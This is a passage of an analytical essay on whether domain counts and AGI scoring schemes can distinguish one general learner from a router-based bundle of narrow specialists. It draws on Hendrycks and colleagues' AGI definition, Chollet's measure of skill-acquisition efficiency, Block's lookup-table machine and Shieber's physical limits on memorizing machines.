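# Whether domain counts can tell one general learner from a bundle of narrow AI systems

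## What a domain count measures, and the two systems it can confuse

AI systems differ greatly in breadth. A chess engine only plays chess, while a chatbot such as ChatGPT can draft a contract, balance a chemical equation and write a program. People in the field call the chess engine narrow AI and the chatbot general-purpose AI, and they use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system roughly as versatile as a person. There is no settled boundary between narrow and general. No empirical test for AGI is generally accepted either, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which the AGI Society, a research association, published after the heads of two large technology companies declared that AGI had arrived. One common substitute is a domain count, in which a tester lists a number of fields and counts those where a system performs well. Testers take a high count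 as a sign of generality. A breadth threshold is a rule that places extra duties or limits on a system because it is competent across many domains.

Regulators want such a measure because they have to decide which systems fall under stricter rules. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind warn that the lack of a clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI could hinder responsible governance. Advocates of narrow AI also need a way to recognize generality. In *Keep the Future Human*, for example, Aguirre (2025) wants governments to hold back systems that combine generality with high autonomy and high intelligence, but to leave powerful specialized tools alone.

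A developer can reach a high domain count in more than one way. One company might build dozens of separate narrow programs and sell them as a single product, while another might build one system that learns new fields readily, and both could have the same count.

### How a tester arrives at the number

A domain is a field of tasks, such as contract law or organic chemistry, that the tester treats as one unit. The tester fixes a list of domains, then chooses tasks and a pass mark for each, such as 70% on a bar exam or a synthesis plan that a working chemist would accept. The domain count is the number of domains in which the system passes, meaning that its score *s*ᵢ in domain *i* is at least the pass mark *t*ᵢ. A strict count discards all other information about the scores, including whether the system passed easily or barely. Some measures keep more of this information by adding up the scores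 instead.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) take this second approach in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Their ten domains are abilities such as memory and vision, whereas a regulator might list sciences or professions, but the domains are tallied in the same way. Each is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

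Every domain breaks down further. On-the-spot reasoning, which covers problems that old habits will not solve, has 2 points for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people believe), 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback. OpenAI's GPT-5 earned full points for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half the points for induction and none for adaptation, which makes 7. GPT-4, released two years earlier, earned none at all. The full results, in points out of 10, are these:

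| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The number of domains a model passes in this table depends heavily on the pass mark. If a pass takes 9 points out of 10, GPT-5 passes three domains and GPT-4 passes none. At 5 points, GPT-5 passes five and GPT-4 two, and at 4 points, GPT-5 passes eight and GPT-4 four. Graders also have some latitude, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give sample questions but do not tie the score to a fixed set of test items. They accept that different people may arrive at different totals for the same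 model.

The published figures are old by the standards of the field. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the center uses the definition on a public dashboard to track the industry's progress toward AGI. Yet the project page that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6 Astra. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, forecast a 50% chance that a company will have publicly released a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

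Other proposals work in a similar way. Burnell and colleagues divide general intelligence into ten faculties of their own. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses a coarser scale. A tester scores each domain 0, 0.5 or 1, averages the scores for the cognitive domains, and then averages that result with the score for sensing and movement.

### Systems A and B

Suppose a regulator has a list of 50 domains and applies stricter rules to any system that passes 30 or more of them. Two companies submit their products.

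System A consists of 40 specialist models behind a router. Its developers trained each of these components on material from one domain. The router decides which component handles a request, so a question about a lease goes to the contract-law model and a question about esters goes to the organic-chemistry model. System A is a bundle, a set of narrow components offered as one system, and its breadth is the sum of what those components cover.

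System B is one model, a general learner, meaning it can acquire competence in domains nobody prepared it for. So far it has learned 40 of the 50 domains, the same 40 that A's specialists cover. It could learn the other ten with some study, but the regulator tests only what each system can do on the day of the test.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Domains 1 to 40 | pass | pass |
| Domains 41 to 50 | fail | fail |
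| Domain count | 40 | 40 |
| Meets the threshold of 30 | yes | yes |

Suppose A and B also have the same underlying score in every domain. No formula that takes only those scores as input can then give the two systems different results, even if it is much more sophisticated than a count. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a plain average lets a high score in one domain make up for failure in another, and replaces it with a family of averages governed by a number *p*. At *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. At *p* = 0 it gives the geometric mean, which a single zero lowers sharply, and at *p* = −1 the harmonic mean, which penalizes low scores even more. Fourati then averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1. GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% (Fourati's starting figure is a point above the total in the table) to 24%. The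 measure is useful to anyone concerned about lopsided systems, but A and B are lopsided in exactly the same way, so it would give them the same score.

The regulator in the example sees one product with one text box, and the test does not reveal how many models it uses, so the regulator could not tell from the test whether A should be counted as 40 systems. AGI Society makes a related point about OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, an unreleased model generated the proposed proof, and GPT-6 Astra then formalized and checked it. Astra may not be able to do everything the unreleased model can. Real products have routers too. Hendrycks and colleagues ran GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, in which software chooses between a quick model and a slower one that reasons at length. Both are broad models, so GPT-5 is very different from System A, but its ten scores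 do not record which model answered which question.

### What the score sheet leaves out

The sheet records a pass in the same way no matter how the system achieved it. A's developers collected material on contract law, trained a model on it, and then did the same for 39 other domains. B may have needed only a few textbooks, because it already knew a good deal about language and argument. A system may also pass because it was trained on data very similar to the test. Hendrycks and colleagues note that companies sometimes do this, and they advise evaluators to rephrase the questions or use different ones on the same subject. They also describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another. For example, a model that retains nothing between sessions can reread a very long transcript each time, and a model with unreliable recall can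 look things up with a search tool. They write that the result can be a "brittle illusion of general capability".

The count also doesn't show what would happen in domain 51. Suppose a customer wants help repairing pipe organs, which is not on the regulator's list and which neither company planned for. A has no component for it. Its router can refuse the request or send it to the nearest specialist, perhaps the one for woodwork, but A can't really improve until its developers build another model. B can work through manuals, make mistakes, take corrections and become competent. This difference between having skills and being able to acquire them is central to the work of the AI researcher François Chollet. It is why ARC Prize, which runs a series of tests based on his ideas, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as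 a human can.

A list of domains can include learning. Hendrycks and colleagues include long-term memory storage, the capacity to keep taking in new information from experience. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on it because, as Khoja and Hiscott explain, their developers froze them after training. But it is worth only 10 points in 100, and GPT-5 reached 57 without it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall while suffering from what they call a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. Setting a threshold on the total alone goes against that advice. If the imaginary regulator replaced one of the ten domains that A and B both fail with a test of learning, B would gain a point and A would not, and both would still be far above 30. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) also objects that Hendrycks and colleagues'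 scheme treats intelligence as a flat checklist and tests each system only once. A single test cannot show whether a system improves from one attempt to the next.

The 40 passes also don't show whether either system can handle tasks that draw on several domains at once, because each test covered one domain. For example, a license for a new solvent might define the compound in a way that leaves out a close chemical variant, which a competitor could then sell without paying. A's contract-law model can read the clause but does not know about the variant, while its chemistry model knows about the variant but cannot interpret the clause. A router that sends each request to one component will miss the loophole. A better router might split the task and pass information between the models, which would be enough for some tasks. B has both bodies of knowledge in one model, which makes it more likely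 to spot the loophole but does not guarantee it. Lists of abilities cover such combinations somewhat better than lists of subjects. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that following a film takes hearing, vision and working memory together, so some of their tests check combinations whether or not the tester intends it.

### Proof and evidence

As A and B show, a count of 40 does not prove that a system is a general learner, because a bundle can have the same count. The count is still evidence of a general learner if general learners reach 40 more often than bundles do. Similarly, a fever does not prove that a patient has an infection, but it is evidence of one because people with infections run fevers far more often than people without them.

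The usual measure of the strength of such evidence is a likelihood ratio, here the probability that a general learner would pass at least 30 of the 50 domains divided by the probability that a bundle would. If every system is one or the other, the regulator multiplies the odds before the test by this ratio to get the odds after it. If, to use invented figures, 80% of general learners and 20% of bundles pass, the ratio is 4, and a regulator who began at even odds should now think the system four times as likely to be a general learner as a bundle. If bundles on the market outnumber general learners by twenty to one, the same result leaves the odds of a general learner at one to five, so the system is still probably a bundle. If the makers of bundles know the list in advance and build for it until 80% of their products also pass, the ratio falls to 1 and passing the test no longer changes the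 odds.

A domain count's value as evidence depends on whether this ratio is greater than 1 for the systems people actually build, and by how much. The possibility of System A shows only that the ratio is finite. Its size depends on how hard it is to make a bundle that broad and how many developers have a reason to try.

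## The difference between having skills and being able to acquire them

A count of 40 domains is weak evidence of a general learner if developers can get the same 40 passes without building one. François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can get a pass this way on any task they know about in advance. AI researchers at the time mostly tracked progress by comparing machines with people at particular tasks, such as board games and video games. Chollet proposed instead to measure how efficiently a system learns.

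Chollet argues that skill, meaning performance on a task as measured now, comes from three sources. These are priors, the knowledge a system has before it starts on the task; experience, the practice or data it then receives; and generalization, the ability to handle situations that differ from those met before. Developers control the first two and can add more of either until the system performs as well as they want. A high score may therefore come from a system that generalizes well, or from one that hardly generalizes but had a great deal of help, and nobody can tell which from the score alone. In Chollet's phrase, developers can "buy" skill. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, an introduction to the organization's tests, still gives this as the reason for not treating skill at particular tasks as intelligence.

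Scores still have some use on this view. Suppose two students get the same mark, one after a week with the textbook and the other after three years of tutoring on past papers. A teacher can conclude that the first student learns faster, but only if the teacher knows how both students prepared.

### How a lookup table buys skill

Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that stores inputs developers have collected, each with its correct answer. When a new input arrives, the program only finds the most similar stored input and returns that input's answer.

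A lender might use such a table to approve or refuse loans, describing each applicant by six numbers, such as income and debt. If the lender divides the range of each number into ten bands, there are 10⁶, or one million, possible combinations. Suppose that applicants with the same combination always deserve the same answer. A table with 10,000 combinations filled covers 1% of them, so for most combinations the closest match is an applicant with a different profile, whose answer may be wrong for the new applicant. A table with all million filled is always right. The program is the same in both cases, so all of the improvement comes from data.

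A developer's knowledge can also replace examples. If the developer knows that only two of the six numbers matter, the table needs 10², or 100, entries instead of 1,000,000, so that knowledge replaces 999,900 examples. A developer who already knew the lender's exact rule could write it into the program and collect no examples.

The full table of loan decisions gives correct answers for applicants it has never stored, so it generalizes a little. But if a new law forbids some of the loans, the table will keep approving them until somebody replaces the entries. It also can't help a landlord choose tenants.

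"Unlimited" data is an idealization. With twelve numbers instead of six, the lender would need a trillion entries, and no lender has had that many applicants. Developers can still get a lot of skill from large amounts of data. Chollet's example from 2019 was OpenAI Five, a system that beat champion players of the video game Dota 2. It had trained on about 45,000 years' worth of play, in a version of the game with only a fraction of the usual characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, it took only days for people who were not champions to find ways to beat it reliably.

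### New to the system or new to its developers

Machine-learning engineers normally test a system on examples they held back during training. Chollet calls success on such a test system-centric generalization, because the examples are new to the system, though they may not be new to the engineers. For example, an engineer who reads a thousand old bar-exam questions might notice a dozen recurring patterns and write a procedure for each. The program could then pass next year's exam without having seen any of its questions, because the engineer knew what was likely to come up.

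Chollet sets a stricter standard, developer-aware generalization, which means handling situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. ARC Prize points out that without this condition, a test may measure how clever the developers were at putting knowledge into the system.

Chollet also grades generalization by how far it reaches:

| Degree | What a system can handle | Example |
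|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases that its developers fully worked out | A tic-tac-toe program that checks every possible game |
| Local | New examples of a known task, after many similar examples | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a wide category of related tasks | A robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee |
| Extreme | New tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, across many domains | A human being |

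The lender's table reaches the local degree of generalization. Chollet placed self-driving cars at the same level in *Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said a car trained in the San Francisco Bay Area would fail in London, where people drive on the left, and even in New York.

System A, the bundle of 40 specialists, generalizes only locally, within each specialist's domain. Its contract-law model can handle a lease it has not seen, and its chemistry model can handle an unfamiliar ester. If the developers add a forty-first model, A will cover another domain but will still generalize only locally. System B can learn pipe-organ repair, which neither B nor its developers prepared for, so its generalization is at least broad. Whether it is extreme depends on how different a task can be from everything B knows before B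 can no longer learn it.

### From one task to many

Psychologists measure a broad ability by giving people a battery of varied tests, assuming that the test-takers have not practiced those particular items. AI researchers adopted this use of varied tests, and by 2019 they had collections of language tests and of Atari video games that required a single system to do well across each collection. But they published the tasks, so developers could prepare for every one.

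Chollet objects that, for this purpose, a list of known tasks is just a longer task. Developers who can produce skill at one task on the list can do the same for the next, so a tester who goes through the whole list has still measured only skill at particular tasks. He told Patel that "general intelligence is not task-specific skill scaled up to many skills", since there are infinitely many possible skills and a system trained on millions of them has still covered almost none of them.

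The same reasoning applies to the regulator's list of 50 domains. If the regulator extends the list to 500 and publishes it, a company has to spend more to build a bundle that passes, but the test still measures the skills a system has rather than its ability to acquire new ones. The regulator could test that ability by withholding some of the domains until the companies had finished their systems. Fresh questions in the published domains would not be enough, because companies could still build a specialist for each domain. Generating the questions automatically would not help much either if developers could use the same generator to produce as much practice material as they liked.

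Most people think someone who plays chess at a high level is intelligent, and Chollet thinks the inference is often reasonable. Nobody is born knowing chess openings, and a player has had at most a few decades of games, so reaching a high level takes efficient learning. Observers know roughly what the player's priors and experience were, even if they never think of it in those terms, but they don't know this about a machine. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions and scoring them with rules that engineers had tuned for chess. That method would not have helped it learn any other skill. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence by itself only if the task consists of learning a wide range of new tasks.

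Breadth is similarly misleading as evidence of an ability to learn. A person competent in 40 professions would have to be a remarkable learner, because nobody lives long enough to qualify in that many at the ordinary pace. A's developers don't have this limit because they can train 40 models at the same time.

### The formal measure

If skill can be bought, a fair measure has to take account of the price. Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as its skill-acquisition efficiency, that is, how much new skill it gains from a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. In section II.2 of the paper he turns this into a formula:

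$$I_{IS,scope}^{\theta_T} = \underset{T \in scope}{Avg}\left[\omega_T \cdot \theta_T \sum_{C \in Cur_T^{\theta_T}}\left[P_C \cdot \frac{GD_{IS,T,C}^{\theta_T}}{P_{IS,T}^{\theta_T} + E_{IS,T,C}^{\theta_T}}\right]\right]$$

*IS* is the intelligent system, and the scope is the set of tasks on which the tester wants to judge it. For each task *T*, the tester picks a sufficient level of skill, θ, and a weight, ω, for how much the task matters. A curriculum *C* is a possible course of training, and the sum runs over the curricula that bring the system to the chosen level. *P* with the subscript *C* is the probability of that curriculum, so a system that reaches the level only some of the time scores lower. Chollet also gives a version of the formula for the best skill a system can attain.

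The fraction carries the main idea. To fill it in, Chollet uses algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. He applies it to the solution of a task, meaning the shortest program that performs the task at the required level, and expresses three quantities as shares of that program's length:

- Priors, the *P* in the denominator, are the share of the solution that the system already contains when training starts.
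- Experience, *E*, is the share that it receives from data during training. Data that repeats what the system already knows adds nothing.
- Generalization difficulty, *GD*, is the share that is still missing after one takes the best possible solution to the training situations, together with what the system knew at the start. It is close to 0 if the test resembles the training and close to 1 if nearly everything has to be worked out afresh.

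Some invented figures show how this separates A from B. Suppose that the shortest program able to pass the contract-law test is 1,000 bits long. A's contract-law model starts with 100 bits and gets 800 from its training data, which leaves 100 that neither supplied. B starts with 300 and gets 100 from a few textbooks, which leaves 600. Suppose also that both always reach the required level and that ω times θ equals 1. The table adds a version of A's model in which lawyers hand-coded most of the rules.

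| | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's contract-law model | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.11 |
| The same, with handwritten rules | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.11 |
| System B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5 |

All three pass contract law and earn one point on the regulator's list, but B's result is more than 13 times as high as the other two. The two versions of A's model have equal results because priors and experience are added together, so it doesn't matter here whether the developers produced the skill through priors or experience.

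If the scope also includes pipe-organ repair, A scores 0 on that task, because its components are fixed and no training can bring it up to the required level. Its average is then about 0.06. If B reaches that level with probability 0.8, with priors of 0.2, experience of 0.3 and a generalization difficulty of 0.5, it scores 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3), or 0.8, on organ repair and averages 1.15. These scores are not percentages, and the scale has no natural maximum. They also depend on what the tester counts as part of the system, since A together with its developers could certainly learn to repair organs.

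Nobody can calculate Chollet's quantities exactly. The logician Yuri Gurevich points out in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) that no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program for every output, or even estimate it to within a fixed margin of error. A tester would also have to choose a programming language, and this choice matters because Chollet's quantities are ratios. Switching languages changes the shortest program's length by at most a fixed amount, which theorists usually treat as harmless, but a fixed amount can greatly change a ratio. In Gurevich's example, a generalization difficulty of 1/100 in one language becomes 1,000,001/1,000,100 in a language where every program is a million bits longer. The same task, for the same system, goes from almost trivial to almost as hard as possible.

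*What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) traces Chollet's definition back to an older measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in which a suitable choice of reference machine can make any software agent score as optimal. Gurevich accepts that choosing a language with little built in would reduce the problem, but it would not make the lengths computable. He does not think Chollet's approach really depends on the formalism, and this seems right. The argument about gaining skill through knowledge and data needs only the rough idea that these can substitute for generalization, and the lookup table shows that without any complexity theory. The formula adds a list of things that a tester has to control or at least report. Chollet acknowledges that the list is incomplete, since learning also takes computing power, time and energy, which the formula leaves out.

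### Objections

Humans are Chollet's example of extreme generalization, but some researchers deny that humans are general at all. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) point out that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, plays much worse than an ordinary chess program. In their view, people adapt very well to the kinds of tasks that mattered to their evolution and badly to others, but cannot see what they are missing. They report a reply by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of any of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

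Chollet concedes most of this. He calls human intelligence "general" only in a limited sense, and his formula gives no result without a specified scope. Goldfeder and colleagues call that a contradiction in terms, but their complaint is about the word "general". They agree with him on the difference between having skills and acquiring them. They want to judge AI by how fast it adapts to new tasks, and they criticize definitions based on performance because testers would need an ever-growing set of benchmarks. Their objection still matters for regulation, because a rule that applies to "general" systems is incomplete until it specifies which range of tasks it covers.

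Chollet built the ARC puzzles on his definition of intelligence. In each puzzle, the solver works out a hidden rule from a few pairs of colored grids. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than intelligence in general. This problem comes from the test's scope, so a different sample of tasks could reduce it without changing the definition.

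Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that defining intelligence by learning would imply that people become less intelligent as they grow up, since studies have found that children learn better than adults. Chollet's formula does not obviously avoid this problem, because an adult's larger store of relevant knowledge goes in the denominator and lowers the score. Chen adds that learning curves can cross, since one student may master the first 90% of a subject faster than another but be slower after that. The formula handles this by fixing a skill level for each task, but the ranking of two systems can then depend on the level the tester chose. Chen's claim that Chollet assumes unlimited data is weaker, since the formula counts relevant data against a system.

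These are good reasons to doubt that learning efficiency is all there is to intelligence. Gurevich asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant for his opinion, and Valiant wondered what real phenomenon Chollet's model was meant to capture, given how broadly people use the word "intelligence". A regulator can leave that question open, because B can learn to repair organs and A cannot, whether or not A deserves to be called intelligent.

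Humans have priors and training too, and Patel asked Chollet why the same kind of preparation should count against a machine. Evolution had billions of years to prepare people to recognize objects and patterns, and children spend years on arithmetic and algebra drills before they can do calculus. Chollet replied that reasoning always needs memory and building blocks, and that he objects only to systems that have nothing more. He proposes comparing humans and machines on tasks for which both have similar priors. The ARC puzzles are meant to draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, goals, number and space that people are born with or pick up very early. This makes the comparison fairer, but it depends on psychologists having described that knowledge correctly, and an AI system may still come to the puzzles with much more preparation than a child.

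Patel had a better objection: the training that gives a model skills may also give it the ability to learn. He cited a Google experiment in which the language model Gemini 1.5 was able to translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after being given a grammar book and a dictionary. Chollet supposed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data and reused it. Patel complained that whenever a model coped with something new, Chollet called it interpolation, or filling in between things the model had already seen. The complaint is fair, because almost any success can be explained that way. Chollet accepted that larger models learn from fewer examples, at least when the new material resembles the old, because they have more reusable pieces to build with. His argument shows that a system can have skills without the ability to learn, but experiments are needed to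 determine whether training on many tasks produces that ability in practice.

Many users will not care how a system came by its skills. A company that needs leases checked wants a system that checks leases. Patel imagined developers recording the screens of every remote worker and training models on the recordings until the models could do all the work. Chollet agreed that memorization could automate almost anything, provided the work did not change. He compared this to a traveler with a complete and permanent map, who could memorize every route and never have to plan one, but he said the real map has unexplored areas and keeps changing. Many insects live successfully on fixed behavior because their surroundings are predictable enough.

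How much the distinction matters depends on how fast things change and who pays for retraining. If leases change slowly, A's developers can retrain the contract-law model every year, and the customer may never notice that it doesn't learn by itself. Skill is also the right thing to measure for a regulator who wants to know what a system can do today, but it is a poor guide to what the system will be able to do next year in a field nobody has tested.

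### The 2019 verdict on deep learning

Chollet described the deep learning systems of the day, which were large neural networks trained on large amounts of data, as brittle and data-hungry. They could not take on new tasks without a lot of work by human researchers. He placed them at the local degree of generalization. As far as he knew, no existing machine-learning technique could make meaningful progress on ARC.

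He still held much the same view in 2024, when he told Patel that GPT-4 had more skills than earlier models but generalized to the same degree. One of his examples was a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. Language models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common on the internet, but failed at nine, although the method is identical. That suggested they had stored particular cases and not the general procedure. He said he would change his mind if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the fly to tasks unlike anything in its training data.

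Soon afterwards, developers began building systems that adjust themselves while working on a problem, and Chollet credited this "test-time adaptation" with major progress on his benchmarks, according to The Decoder. In the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), Chollet, Knoop and colleagues identify the theme of that year's competition as loops that repeatedly improve a candidate program for a single puzzle. By contrast, Chollet (2025) wrote in the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization".

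The 2019 verdict is now out of date. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the second version of ARC in the 2026 competition. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the third version with ARC Prize's standard software around the model and 99.9% with OpenAI's. The argument about skill does not depend on the verdict, and it also applies to these scores. When Patel asked whether a score of 80% on the original ARC would put AI on track for AGI, Chollet answered "quite possibly", but he wanted the model's training to contain nothing designed to anticipate the test.

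## Whether enough breadth rules out a collection of narrow mechanisms

Developers can give a system skill in any domain they know about in advance, but each domain takes separate work. With enough domains, that work might become impossible, and then only a system that generalizes could perform well in all of them. This argument, which is almost four hundred years old, is the best one for treating breadth as evidence of generality.

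René Descartes made it in Part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), where he asked how people could tell a machine in human shape from a real human being. One of his two tests was conversation, since he thought no machine could answer sensibly whatever people said to it. The other was breadth. Descartes accepted that a machine might do some things better than people, as a clock keeps better time than they can. But he expected it to fail at other things, because each part of a machine needs a particular arrangement for each particular action, whereas reason is a "universal instrument" that works on every occasion. The argument has six steps:

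1. A special mechanism works only on the kind of occasion its maker designed it for.
2. Life presents so many kinds of occasion that no machine could hold a special mechanism for each.
3. A machine that has only special mechanisms will therefore fail on some occasions.
4. Reason works on every occasion.
5. Anything that acts well on all of life's occasions must have either a special mechanism for each or a general ability such as reason.
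6. By step 2 it cannot have all the mechanisms, so it has the general ability.

Descartes believed that machines contain only special mechanisms, so he concluded that no machine could pass for a person. Someone who doesn't share that belief can still accept the last two steps and infer that a machine that did act well everywhere would have a general ability. Whether that inference holds then depends on step 2, a claim about quantities. Descartes called a machine with enough mechanisms "morally impossible", which in his day meant impossible in practice, though not a contradiction.

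### Block's lookup machine

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. The test is broad because the judge may bring up any subject. But the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that would pass it without any intelligence.

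Suppose the test lasts an hour. Programmers list every conversation that two parties could type in that time in which one party's remarks all make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a conversation that begins with it and prints the second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine randomly picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and prints the fourth, and so on until the hour is up. Unlike the lender's partly filled table, this list has an entry for everything the judge could type. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". For a longer test, the programmers would only have to write a longer list.

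Block knew that the list would be enormous. He took an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and guessed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's test might contain 100 such sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the size did not matter because he was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, and a single logically possible counterexample refutes a definition.

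Block also considered a judge who keeps the length of the test secret, so that the programmers don't know how long a list to write. He answered that people have limits too, since few could get through a ninety-year test.

These replies protect Block's conclusion about the meaning of "intelligence", but they do much less to weaken breadth as evidence. A regulator wants to know what kind of system a company has built, and can ignore systems that nobody could build.

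### How long a memorizing machine would last

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible and works out the longest test it could pass in the physical world.

A judge hears only a few of the possible conversations, so Shieber first has to justify generalizing from this sample. Suppose the judge picks conversations at random and the machine does well in more than 75% of them. A machine that can't handle even half of all possible conversations could do this well by luck, but Shieber shows that the probability after *k* conversations is below *e*^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The judge can therefore conclude, with very little risk of error, that the machine could handle at least half of all possible conversations.

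A machine that relied on memory would have to store replies for all of those. The number of possible conversations doubles with every bit of information they contain, so there are 1,024 conversations of 10 bits and more than a million of 20 bits. A machine with room for *M* bits can therefore cover conversations of only about log₂ *M* bits. For *M*, Shieber uses a generous estimate of the storage capacity of the whole universe:

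| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Smallest length at which space could store anything | 10⁻³⁵ meters |
| Capacity, at one bit per cube of that size | 10¹⁰⁵ bits per cubic meter |
| Upper limit on the volume of the universe | 10⁷⁹ cubic meters |
| Total capacity | 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which Shieber raises to 10²⁰⁰ |
| Longest conversation, log₂ 10²⁰⁰ | about 670 bits |
| In English, at about 5 bits per word | about 140 words |
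| At 200 words per minute | less than a minute |

A word carries only about five bits because English is so predictable that each character adds roughly one bit.

The limit hardly depends on the physics, because the length of conversation a machine can memorize grows only with the logarithm of its storage. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the machine would still run out of replies after about 800 words, or four minutes. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, recalculates the original limit as 36.6 seconds, then lowers it to about 27 seconds because signals would take billions of years to cross a machine as large as the universe, and the machine must be small enough to answer in time. A ball of storage with a radius of one mile and a density of one terabit per cubic centimeter would last 5.6 seconds. Shieber says in a 2015 blog post, *in support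 of behavioral tests of intelligence*, that a test of a few seconds "is no Turing Test at all".

So a machine that talks sensibly for several minutes, on subjects the judge chooses freely, must be working out at least some of its replies. Step 2 of Descartes's argument is correct for stored replies. Shieber claims only to have answered Block, and leaves open whether another argument might show the test is inadequate.

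A machine could store some conversations and improvise the rest with simple tricks. Block himself suggested such a hybrid, using the tricks of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and building a stock question around them. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, insists that defenders of Block's argument stick to a complete table and not fall back on "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". This demand is reasonable for open conversation, because nobody has described tricks that would be good enough, but it is less reasonable for a domain count. There, the alternative to a general learner is a set of specialists such as System A's, which engineers know how to build.

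McDermott also questions whether the complete table would be as stupid as Block thought, since software could in principle generate it from a working computer model of a mind. The size argument does not depend on who is right, because nobody will ever have such a table.

### What a system's size adds to its score

The tables that developers can build are much smaller than Block's, but their size is still informative. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, compares the number of independent outputs a system can produce with the length of its full description, program and data included. A 10 × 10 multiplication table takes about 700 bits and the rules for carrying digits take about 100 more, which together are enough to multiply numbers of any length. A 100 × 100 table has 10,000 entries but no answer for 101 × 101. Choi says that a system memorizes if its description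 has to grow with the number of its outputs, and knows a domain if a description of fixed size covers an unlimited number of them.

Some systems fall in between. A circuit that adds fixed-width numbers is far smaller than a table of sums, but doubling the width takes about twice as many parts. Choi describes such a circuit as computing without knowing. System A is similar, because every new domain requires another specialist.

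There is a theorem behind this connection between size and generalization. Leslie Valiant proved it in 1984, and Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), uses it to explain why simple hypotheses that fit the data tend to be right. Suppose a tester picks *m* yes-or-no questions at random and a program answers all of them correctly. Let |*H*| be the number of different programs it might have been, ε the error rate the tester will accept on further questions, and δ the acceptable risk that the sample is misleading. The tester needs

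$$m = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}$$

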